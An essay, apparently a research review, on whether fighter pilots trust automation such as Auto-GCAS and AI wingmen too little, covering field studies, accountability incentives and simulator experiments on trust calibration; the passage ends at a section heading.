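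Some distrust came from rumours. The researchers heard gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed was carrying it. Some pilots believed they had flown Auto-GCAS when they had flown a different system, and the Air Force probably added to the confusion by giving similar acronyms to different equipment. Test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it to them, rather than a manager or an engineer.

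In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) attribute the test pilots' trust mainly to the system's avoidance of false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the chevrons and a recovery that resembled the one they had learned to fly. This article reports on the same 15 pilots, so it isn't independent confirmation. Koltai and colleagues admit that people who had helped develop the system may have been biased in its favour, and that squadron pilots might react differently.

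### Three years in the squadrons

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and researchers followed squadron pilots from 2015 to 2018. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) describes the first year of interviews. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation by Joseph Lyons, an AFRL research psychologist who took part in the study, summarises all three years and is the source of the following figures.

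| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in Auto-GCAS | Rate of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The last column appears to show the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, since Lyons links its rise to pilots' growing direct experience.

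In the first year, pilots had good reasons to be cautious. The new software produced many early errors, few pilots understood it, and both good and bad stories about it circulated. How pilots interpreted an error depended on whether they had the technical information to explain it. This fits the experiment in which students kept their trust in an imperfect aid once they knew why it might err. For the pilots, the explanation probably helped them judge the system correctly.

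However, pilots already accepted the case for having the system, and they liked the chevrons. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyses a survey of 142 F-16 pilots, probably the same 142 as in Lyons's first year. Pilots who considered Auto-GCAS useful were much more likely to report using it. Ease of use was moderately related to how useful they considered it. A single survey can't show whether pilots used the system because they considered it useful or the reverse, since using it also gives them more chances to find it useful.

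The most persuasive evidence was a video of a student pilot. Shapiro describes how the student passed out during a turn of more than 8 g while practising with his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, who was flying a separate F-16. According to Fighter Sweep, the student was at about 17,000 feet with the afterburner on, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. O'Sullivan repeatedly called to him to recover. Below 4,400 feet, with less than four seconds left, the F-16 rolled upright and pulled up. O'Sullivan didn't know whether his student had woken up in time or the computer had saved him until they watched the head-up display recording.

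Lyons calls a student's save, and the video of it, the "tipping point" in the second year. By the third year the video was well known among F-16 pilots, and he says the save of a student and an instructor "sealed the deal". Lyons doesn't suggest this, but the instructor may have mattered because a pilot who believed that CFIT weeds out the weak could dismiss a student's blackout as a beginner's mistake, but would find it harder to say the same about an instructor.

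Stories like these gave pilots information they could not get from their own flying. The test programme's 1,670 successful recoveries were better evidence of reliability than any one rescue, but few squadron pilots knew much about the system, and the recoveries took place in planned tests, while the rescues happened to people in their own line of work. Pilots also heard about rescues from colleagues in person. Air Force Reserve Command describes how an allied student pilot whom Auto-GCAS had saved after a blackout visited Edwards Air Force Base with his instructor and met the squadron that had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after one of the squadron's pilots, who had died in a CFIT accident.

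Pilots were also becoming familiar with the recovery itself. The F-16's Pilot Activated Recovery System performs a similar recovery when a disoriented pilot activates it. From the second year, squadrons told pilots to use it in training so they could feel the aircraft roll and pull without being in real danger. Instructors made Auto-GCAS part of the standard curriculum, and pilots began using the chevrons when they practised strafing.

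Pilots came to trust the system before it was perfect. In the second year, trust was rising even as concern grew about a new kind of nuisance, and in the third year the engineers' fix had still not arrived. By then pilots could predict the nuisance and had some control over it. Their trust seems to have been well calibrated, in that they tolerated a known fault in a system they knew could save them.

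The rescues, the training and the greater familiarity came in the same few years, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the rise in trust. The number of survey responses also fell from 142 to 77, and if sceptical pilots were less likely to keep answering, trust would have appeared to rise even if nobody had changed his mind. That is unlikely to explain a change from moderate to universal trust, but it may have made the change look larger than it was.

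The change is what one would expect if pilots had doubted the system mainly because they hadn't seen it work. Resistance from wounded pride should have lasted longer. However, Auto-GCAS threatens a fighter pilot's pride less than most automation does. It acts only in the last moments before a crash, when the pilot has already failed to act, and then returns control. It doesn't aim the gun or decide whom to attack, and when it saves an unconscious pilot, it isn't replacing a skill that pilots are ranked on. Its acceptance is therefore poor evidence that pilots would welcome automation of the parts of the job they are proud of.

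According to StrategyPage's *Support* (2018), pressure from pilots had brought the F-35 version forward by about seven years. The claim is plausible but thinly supported, and the Air Force had planned since at least 2009 to put Auto-GCAS on the F-35, where it entered service in 2019.

### Counting the saves

The first aircraft that automatic ground collision avoidance was credited with saving was an F-16 over Syria, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The system had four saves by May 2016, and by July 2020 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

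Crediting Auto-GCAS with preventing a crash requires judging what the pilot would have done without it, and the Air Force Safety Center and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, disagree about how many saves it has made in the F-22. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents that the Safety Center counts as saves. Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them, from June 2020, when a disoriented pilot in Alaska rolled almost upside down and dived. The system began its recovery at 13,520 feet above sea level, and the aircraft was about 2,600 feet above the ground when the recovery ended.

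In the December 2016 incident, the pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute without realising it when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about 10 seconds from the water at that rate. He recovered the aircraft himself, but the Safety Center counts this as a save because he probably would not have noticed in time without the alert. In March 2021, a pilot searching for his opponent in a practice dogfight dived towards the Pacific at about 800 miles per hour. The system took control at 4,520 feet, and he came within 1,730 feet of the water.

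The F-22's software partly explains the disagreement. On the F-16 and F-35, Auto-GCAS responds to the terrain, but on the F-22 it uses a fixed minimum height that the pilot sets. It can therefore take over while the pilot still has room to recover, so it is less certain that he would have crashed. The F-22 also records less of the data that Lockheed Martin normally analyses. The company says it follows the judgement of a Defense Department safety office, so two parts of the Pentagon seem to have reached different conclusions. Lockheed Martin counts 11 F-16 pilots and one F-22 pilot saved, or 12 in total. If the Safety Center is right about the F-22, the total is 14.

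Pilots' behaviour could also affect the count. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service, and AFRL's count passed that number within about four years. The forecast may have been too cautious. But if some pilots fly lower because they have Auto-GCAS, as one of the test pilots did, the count may include rescues from danger they would otherwise have avoided. Testing this would require comparing how low pilots flew before and after they received the system.

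### How often do pilots switch it off?

Pilots can turn Auto-GCAS on or off during operations, according to Lyons and colleagues, but the Air Force appears to have published no figures on how often they do. The best available evidence is one line in Lyons's slides about the first year. He reports that policies varied, some units flew with the system off, and pilots turned it off for formation flights, but he gives no numbers and doesn't say whether these practices continued.

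Some of this may have been disuse, but the pilots may not have chosen it. A pilot who turns the system off because squadron rules require it may still trust it completely. Caution could also have been reasonable in formation flying, because an unexpected roll and pull-up is dangerous with another aircraft a few feet away, and the software was still producing errors. The designers had intended the system to work safely in close formation, but turning it off there would count as disuse only if the evidence available to the squadrons showed that it did.

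Fatal crashes are a poor place to look for pilots who had switched the system off, because most fighters that fly into the ground do so for other reasons. Several years after the system entered service, only about two-thirds of F-16s had it, according to Popular Science. The U.S. Air Force (2021) found that an F-16 pilot who died in a controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accident in Michigan in December 2020 had failed to recover from spatial disorientation at night. That finding doesn't by itself show whether he had refused an aid.

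In an earlier accident, on 1 December 2014, Captain William Dubois flew an F-16 equipped with Auto-GCAS into the ground while returning to a base in the Middle East before dawn. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, he descended for 32 seconds without recognising the danger and pulled up only in the last second. Auto-GCAS was working normally but did not intervene because he had lowered his landing gear. The system turns off when the gear is down, since an aircraft has to approach the ground to land. Someone who knew only that the aircraft had Auto-GCAS and that it had not intervened might have wrongly concluded that he had switched it off.

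Colleagues described Dubois as one of the best pilots in his squadron. He had recently qualified as an instructor, and his commanders expected to send him to the Air Force's elite Weapons School, so his death is hard to reconcile with the idea that CFIT kills only weak pilots. Investigators learned the state of his ground avoidance systems from the crash recorder. If the Air Force collected the same data from ordinary flights, it could probably find out how often pilots fly with Auto-GCAS off, and whether they do so by choice.

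## How does being held accountable change whether a pilot follows a machine?

Pilots might leave a good aid off because they are the ones who will have to explain the result. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's actions to people who can reward or punish them. It could make pilots use automation less or more, depending on which mistake they expect to have worse consequences for them.

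### Who answers for the aircraft

Under US federal aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it. The European Union's rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", including when the autopilot is flying. Both sets of rules mainly concern civil aircraft, but the US Air Force's flight rules give its pilots in command similar authority.

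Pilots share responsibility for the use of weapons with commanders and planners. *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026) describes the American arrangement from the point of view of an F-15 instructor pilot. Commanders decide what an operation should achieve, and planners turn this into rules of engagement. The pilot has to verify that a target is an enemy, choose a suitable weapon and obey the rules of engagement and the law of war.

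The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. Most European states have accepted Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) points out that customary law places a similar duty on US forces.

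After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually holds two investigations. A safety board looks for ways to prevent future accidents, and commanders may not use its findings to punish anyone. A separate accident board gathers evidence for possible legal or disciplinary action and publishes its president's opinion of the cause. EU law requires civil accident investigators to find causes without assigning blame or liability.

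Pilots rarely face crash investigations, but they have a debrief after every flight. If a pilot fires at the wrong aircraft in an exercise because the aid labelled it a foe, that may not excuse his mistake. His colleagues can still ask why he did not check the label against something else.

### When refusing the aid is the safer choice

A little algebra shows how blame could cause disuse. Let p be the probability that the aid is right. Let F be the blame a pilot expects if he follows the aid and it is wrong, and O the blame he expects if he overrides it and it was right. Following the aid has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and overriding it has an expected cost of pO. A pilot who only wants to minimise blame therefore follows the aid if

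p/(1 − p) > F/O.

If the aid is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1, so the pilot overrides it only if F is more than nine times O. But in the earlier friend-or-foe example, the aid's chance of being right fell to 69% once the pilot disagreed with it. The odds are then 18 to 8, so he overrides it if F is more than 2.25 times O.

Suppose a pilot gets four times as much blame for a mistake made by following the aid as for one made by overriding it, and both mistakes do the Air Force equal harm. Over 100 calls, the pilot and the aid disagree 26 times. If he always defers, he is wrong in 8 of those, at 4 units of blame each, for a total of 32. If he always overrides, he is wrong in 18, at 1 unit each, for a total of 18. He therefore overrides, even though he may know the aid is more accurate than he is, and the Air Force gets 80 correct calls instead of 90. The same pilot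 would accept the aid's answer about an aircraft he had not yet formed a view on, because the aid is right nine times as often as it is wrong, and following it wrongly brings only four times the blame.

Accountability does not have to cause this problem. If blame is proportional to harm, a pilot who minimises blame also minimises harm. Disuse becomes rational for the pilot only when F/O, the ratio of blame for following a wrong aid to blame for overriding a right one, is above the odds that the aid is right, while the same ratio for harm is below those odds.

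One reason F/O might be too high is that wrongly following the aid is easier to discover than wrongly overriding it. A pilot who fires on a mislabeled aircraft may leave a wreck, whereas an enemy he spares by wrongly ignoring a label may fly home without anyone learning of the mistake. Suppose colleagues judge both mistakes equally harshly, but discover 90% of cases in which a pilot wrongly followed the aid and 20% of those in which he wrongly overrode it. F/O is then 4.5, which is enough to make him override the aid whenever he disagrees with it.

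The model leaves out a pilot's other motives, including staying alive and winning. Applying it also requires values for F and O, which no published study seems to have measured among fighter pilots. Experiments have addressed the simpler question of what people do with an aid when they know they will be held accountable for their performance.

### Accountability in experiments

The best-known test is a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which students worked on a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the other students. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

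The researchers measured misuse, though, not disuse. They counted omission errors, in which people miss an event because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the aid despite having better information. They did not count cases in which people rejected correct advice.

In a related study, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated missions, and half the students had a monitoring aid. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report 6 and gave wrong instructions on another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the unreported events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, although they knew their gauges were always accurate. But on the 88 events where the aid was right, they responded correctly about 83 times, compared with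 72 for students without it.

Suppose accountability had frightened the aided students into ignoring the aid completely. Judging by the unaided group, they would have made almost no omission errors and no commission errors. An experimenter who counted only these errors would have thought their automation bias had disappeared and called this an improvement, even though they would have handled about 84 of the 100 events correctly instead of 89.

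The accountable students in the 2000 experiment probably did not go that far, because answering for overall performance gave them a reason to use good advice. But the researchers did not report how often each group rejected the aid when it was right, so we can't rule out an increase in disuse.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared when students were held accountable. This suggests that accountable people rely less on a poor aid, as they should. The study leaves a similar gap, because it does not show whether accountable students also rejected more of a good aid's correct answers.

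Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliner-type cockpits fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Pilots already answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instructions may not have added much. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, in which case the feeling did not cause the checking.

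Merely telling people that they are responsible may have little effect in other jobs too. *Check the box!* describes an experiment in which people chose job applicants with an AI system. In one task, the 32 participants who were told they were responsible clicked on slightly more of the detailed information than the 28 in the control group (an average of 32 clicks against 28), but spent less time on it (207 seconds against 234). Participants within each group varied so much that these differences mean little.

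The closest evidence that accountability can cause disuse comes from business. In *Do the Right Thing*, people whom the researchers classed as "creatives" made predictions using research data and their own judgement. Those who were held accountable gave the research less weight than those who were not. Someone who expects to answer to colleagues who admire individual judgement may try to display it. Fighter pilots could easily react the same way, though their colleagues also admire results.

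Accountability also made participants in that study more confident in their predictions, whether or not they were accurate. Lee and Moray's model of trust and self-confidence implies that this extra confidence could lead to disuse even in a pilot who is not thinking about blame. But the study did not involve automation. Accountable people also relied more on their own judgement when the research was a poor guide to the problem, which is sensible.

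Accountability does not always make people less willing to work with a machine. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) found that it increased sharing in a task that 40 people performed with an AI system. These mixed results fit the view in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) that accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on the circumstances. For a pilot, those circumstances probably include whether the people at his debrief trust the aid.

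### Losing respect for using an aid

Besides risking blame for mistakes, the pilot may lose some respect simply for using the aid. If c is this loss of respect, he follows the aid only if (1 − p)F + c < pO. Even if the aid is never wrong, he uses it only if c is smaller than O. Making the aid more reliable reduces the expected blame for following it, (1 − p)F, but may not reduce c.

The penalty c does not have to be large to stop a pilot from deferring to the aid. If F and O are equal and the aid has a 69% chance of being right, a pilot who wants to avoid blame should defer unless c exceeds about 38% of the blame for one wrong override.

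Doctors seem to be judged less able when they use a diagnostic aid. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), participants in all four experiments gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to a doctor who used no aid. Students playing patients did so even when the other doctor's aid had been developed by a prestigious medical centre. So did 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room and 131 senior medical students. The medical students matter most for the comparison with pilots, because a squadron's opinion of a pilot comes from people who know the job.

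*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found the same problem with AI use in offices. In four experiments with 4,439 people, participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated for using AI, and observers did judge AI users that way. The expectation alone could deter a pilot from using automation, even if his colleagues did not care.

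In another experiment, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025, *Research*) showed reviewers identical computer code but told some of them that the engineer had used AI. Those reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, found that people also paid workers less if they used AI.

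The reviewers may have been fair, because someone who writes good code without help has demonstrated more personal skill than someone who produces the same code with AI. But it would be a mistake to reward unaided skill when only the code matters. A squadron has some reason to value both unaided skill and results, because an aid may fail or an enemy may jam it, but it should still want its pilots to use a working aid when the outcome matters.

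The penalty also depends on the task. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, it disappeared in Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, and frequent AI users were less likely to consider other users lazy. If pilots are similar, those who use software to sort radar contacts should lose little respect, and the stigma should fade as more of the squadron uses the software. None of these experiments involved judging fighter pilots, so the size of any penalty for them is unknown.

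### When overriding the machine is the riskier choice

Blame can also make people defer to automation. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance system displayed a command to climb, but an air traffic controller told the crew to descend, and they did. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system's command, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

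EU rules now require pilots to follow such a command immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who follows a wrong command can therefore say he was obeying the rules, while one who overrides a right command has broken them. This makes O larger relative to F, which is probably a sensible way to prevent disuse of a system with a good record.

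Recording can have the same effect. In the earlier example, colleagues discovered only 20% of wrong overrides. If the aircraft recorded every recommendation and the squadron reviewed them all, the squadron might discover 90% of both kinds of mistake. F/O would fall from 4.5 to 1, and the pilot would have no reason to override an aid that was probably right.

A squadron can penalize wrong overrides so heavily that a pilot misuses the aid, following it when he should override it. In the version of the example where the pilot could see clearly in half of his calls, he was right in about five of every six clear-air disagreements with the aid. If the squadron penalized a wrong override more than about 5.4 times as heavily as wrongly following the aid, he would defer to the aid even in those disagreements.

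The law of war could also make it legally riskier for a pilot to refuse an aid. The Lieber Institute argues that autonomous wingmen can give a pilot longer to decide when and how to strike, and links this to a rising standard for the precautions he is expected to take. If a wingman's sensors could have shown him that a target was civilian, he may find it harder to argue that checking was not feasible. The duty to take precautions also gives him no reason to accept a wingman's identification of a target blindly.

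A person who has an aid may also feel less responsible for what happens. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* calls this psychological distance a "moral buffer" and warns that military decision aids may create it. Hurley argues that AI makes the human's burden heavier, because a pilot must answer for actions that a machine carries out. The two claims are compatible, since a person can feel less responsible while having more to answer for.

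### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator for a system he had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's analogy the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame.

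One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people aboard died. The crew made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying. French investigators also criticised training and cockpit design, so the crew did not take all the blame.

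The original inequality does not fully account for how the crumple zone affects a fighter pilot with an autonomous wingman. He cannot override a wingman that acts faster than he can respond, so his last real choice may be whether to let it act at all. If he expects blame for whatever it does, he can protect himself by keeping it on a simple patrol. That would be disuse if the wingman could safely have done more, even though he never rejected a recommendation.

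Elish's argument explains why an operator might behave this way, but her cases concern how people assign blame after an accident. To test the effect on pilots, researchers would need to give them the same automated wingman under different rules about who is held accountable for its mistakes, then compare the tasks they assign to it.

### Dividing responsibility with an autonomous aircraft

Such rules are becoming an immediate concern for the US Air Force, because an F-22 pilot has already directed an uncrewed wingman in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Hurley says, from anecdotal evidence, that many of the people involved lack a shared understanding of who should answer for such aircraft.

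His solution is to divide decisions between planners and pilots. Planners would make decisions that affect more than the immediate fight, such as how much risk to accept or how far a wingman may depart from its planned time over the target. Pilots would control purely tactical tasks. An uncrewed aircraft could supply sensor data to help identify a contact, but only a human could declare it hostile or give clearance to fire.

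This would protect a pilot from blame for planners' decisions. But Hurley rejects the idea that humans and machines can share responsibility as a team, and insists that humans alone must answer for physical action in battle. The pilot would therefore still answer for the wingman's tactical mistakes, which could make him reluctant to use it. Hurley also worries about moral injury, the lasting distress of being involved in something that violates one's moral beliefs. A pilot could suffer that even if a board cleared him, so rules about blame cannot remove all of F.

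*Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes settling responsibility before launch, through "advance control directives". Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, also wants policy to define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement, not just for what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Both approaches suit a weapon that acts too fast for anyone to supervise closely, but they depend on people foreseeing the situations that matter, which is difficult in air combat.

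Another option is to give the machine less freedom as the stakes rise. Under a proposal from West Point's Modern War Institute, a system could reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but would need a human's approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm. This would limit how much the pilot could be blamed for minor decisions while leaving him responsible for the most serious ones.

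Some proposals would give part of the responsibility to people outside the cockpit. An article for the U.S. Naval Institute recommends certifying each AI system for particular missions, much as the Navy qualifies pilots for particular aircraft. Specialists, probably at wing level, would review new versions of the software and override decisions outside its approved limits. By contrast, War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* would make commanders responsible for every authority and risk. That would give the pilot less to fear from using an AI wingman if "commander" means a senior officer, but more if it means the pilot directing the wingman.

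The most detailed proposal for pilots is in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), a War on the Rocks article. Search, a test pilot, has flown with the autonomous software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen. He calls for an "agent manual" that would teach operators how to supervise the software on any aircraft that uses it.

He is concerned that autonomous software can do something both correct and unexpected. On an early flight, the software had to hold a height and speed while staying inside an area on a map, and it had to choose which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search took over and put the aircraft on a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Overriding the software did very little harm in a test. In combat, an odd turn might draw an enemy away from the pilot, and correcting it could take away that protection.

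Search says that existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, and that without better guidance, pilots under stress will reject whatever they do not understand. The manual he proposes would rate tasks by their difficulty for the software, express the risk as a probability, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. It would also set out the operator's responsibility for the software's behaviour as conditions change. Otherwise, he argues, operators will have no reason to trust these systems or take responsibility for them.

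The manual would give pilots and accident boards a common estimate of p in the inequality. A pilot who followed the software on a task the manual rates as safe would have a defence if it went wrong, so F would fall. If he overrode the software, he would have to explain why, so O would rise.

A useful manual would need more than one probability for each task. Suppose the software performs a task correctly 98% of the time, and its behaviour surprises the pilot in 5% of the correct cases and 60% of the failures. When the pilot is surprised, the chance that the software is right falls from 98% to about 80%. The manual would therefore have to include how often correct behaviour surprises pilots, which the Air Force can learn only by letting some surprising manoeuvres continue in tests where that is safe.

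## Do today's fighter pilots trust AI advisers and wingmen too little?

The published research does not show that fighter pilots trust AI too little. Most studies measure how much pilots trust a machine, or how often they take over from it, without establishing whether its performance would justify more trust. Disuse is even harder to show, because researchers have to observe a pilot declining to use the machine when it would have done better. A few studies come close to doing this.

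### Measuring trust in a dogfight

Much of the American research comes from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019), DARPA expected fighters to fly with increasingly capable drones and chose dogfighting as a demanding test of trust between pilots and AI. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* describes the more concrete aim of finding out whether pilots trust the AI or take over from it.

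*Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) outlines how ACE researchers measure a pilot's trust in an AI that is flying his aircraft. The pilot divides his attention between the dogfight and a mission commander's task while a device on his helmet tracks his eyes. If he trusts the AI, he should spend less time watching it and get more of the other task done.

Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who directed operational testing of the F-35, also proposed measuring the average number of flight hours between disengagements, when a human takes over, as self-driving car companies do with miles. But a disengagement rate depends on both the AI and the pilot. Suppose an AI flies 100 practice dogfights and makes a dangerous error in five of them. One pilot takes over in those five. Another takes over in five different fights, in which the AI was flying well. Their disengagement rates are identical,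 but the first pilot made no mistakes, while the second took over needlessly five times and missed all five dangerous errors.

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried such measures in real flight. Nine pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School managed a mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how often they checked on it and how hard they were working, and validated these measures against questionnaires. The experiment can't show disuse, because the researchers left it to later work to judge whether the pilots' trust was too low, too high or appropriate.

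Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes comparing a pilot's trust in the AI with the AI's trustworthiness as the next step for SoarTech, which led the first phase of the trust research. A presentation to the defence industry association NDIA explains how this could work. Sensors and the pilot's behaviour would give a running estimate of his trust, while a third party would estimate the AI's trustworthiness from its past performance in similar situations. Its overall average would be a poor guide because an AI may be good in turning fights but poor near the ground.

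The two estimates would still need a common scale, because a heart rate can't be compared directly with a success rate. Researchers could avoid this problem by looking at pilots' decisions instead. If a pilot often takes over where the AI has almost always done well, and then does worse than the AI would have, the pilot trusts it too little.

In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots decide where to direct their attention. DARPA funded part of the work through ACE. Pilots did combat-related tasks during real air combat manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to be flying, though its control was simulated. With the attention system, pilots did their tasks better, had a lower mental workload and trusted the agent more.

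The rise in trust doesn't show that pilots had trusted the agent too little before. It may have been justified, or the system may have made them overconfident. But the experiment is relevant to a kind of under-use that disengagement rates don't measure, in which a pilot leaves an autopilot on but watches it so closely that it saves him hardly any effort. If each check takes one second, a pilot who checks every three seconds spends a third of his time on it, and one who checks every ten seconds spends a tenth. Checking every ten seconds is better only if a fault can't become dangerous within that time, which would be a rash assumption in a dogfight near the ground.

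### Judging wingmen in a simulator

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) will follow pilots' orders and also give them recommendations. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) examines how people respond to such recommendations. Scielzo and Lin work for CAE, the simulation and training company that paid for the study. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions against enemy air defences in an F-16 simulator, directing four CCAs from a tablet.

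Each mission contained five possible targets, some of them decoys. The drones combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each target, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against each drone's readings. After each decision, they learned whether it had been correct.

The experimenters controlled the accuracy of the scores. According to the paper, the scores were right for all five targets in one mission and wrong for all five in another. In a third mission they were right for the first three targets and then wrong, and in the fourth they were wrong for the first three and then right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in the two that began with bad ones. They also followed a larger share of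 the recommendations when most of them were good.

This pattern looks like reasonable calibration, but the paper describes the design inconsistently. Its outline of the experiment lists the scores as wrong throughout one of the missions in which participants reported high trust, which would mean they trusted an aid that was wrong five times in a row. The description in the text is more plausible, because participants found out about each mistake and would probably have stopped trusting such an aid.

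Trust did not recover much when an aid that had started badly began to get things right. This may have been reasonable, because a pilot who has just watched the aid fail three times out of three has little reason to believe it the fourth time. A simple way to estimate probabilities from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. By this rule, the aid has a 1 in 5 chance of being right about the fourth target and, if it is, a 2 in 6 chance of being right about the fifth. Rejecting both recommendations would therefore be reasonable, and would not count as disuse even if both turned out to be correct.

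The experiment could still show disuse, because the researchers knew the truth, the recommendation and the participant's decision in every case. They would have to count how often pilots rejected correct recommendations from an aid they had reason to trust. Scielzo and Lin instead report overall compliance rates, with pilots and novices combined. Even in the two better missions, the scores were right for only eight out of ten targets, so a pilot who followed every recommendation would have followed some wrong ones.

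Participants' reported trust did not reliably predict what they did. The trust ratings they entered during a mission had no significant relationship with their performance. Trust reported in a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with compliance, at 0.48, but this accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in compliance. Some of the correlation probably arose because better recommendations increased both trust and compliance.

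Pilots scored higher than novices on a questionnaire about their general readiness to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). This is further evidence against a general aversion to automation among pilots, but the pilots were much older, averaging 50 years old against the novices' 33. Older participants tended to score slightly higher, though the trend was not statistically significant. Some of the pilots had flown attack helicopters rather than fighters, and given their age, many had probably left operational squadrons. Pilots now in their twenties might respond differently.

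A pilot with several drone wingmen also has to decide how much one drone's mistake should affect his trust in the others. In a 2009 experiment, Keller and Rice found that errors by an unreliable aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids in the same system, which researchers call the pull-down or contagion effect. If this effect occurred in fighter pilots, one faulty CCA could lead them to under-use a whole formation.

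Joseph Lyons, who had studied trust in Auto-GCAS, tested with Janine Mator and others whether one drone's error lowers pilots' trust in the reliable ones, in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that 13 experienced fighter pilots, active and retired, each completed six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four drone wingmen (CCAs). In four of the scenarios, one drone made an error. The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when another drone had made an error, but they found the faulty drones more mentally demanding to manage.

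In this task, trusting each drone on its own record was sensible. But an experiment with 13 pilots could easily miss a modest effect, and Lyons warned that others needed to repeat it. The error was also mild. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a presentation of the design, Mator and Piper describe how the faulty drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots might have reacted more strongly if it had attacked the wrong target, especially if all four drones ran the same software, since it would then be reasonable to doubt the other three.

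At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four drones to attack a ground target. The researchers could therefore measure his behaviour as well as his reported trust. But he had to choose a drone, so he could not show disuse by making the attack himself. Avoiding the faulty drone wouldn't have been a mistake, because he had three others without a known fault. To measure disuse, the researchers would have to let him attack the target himself and compare his results with the drones'.

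### A French route-finding aid

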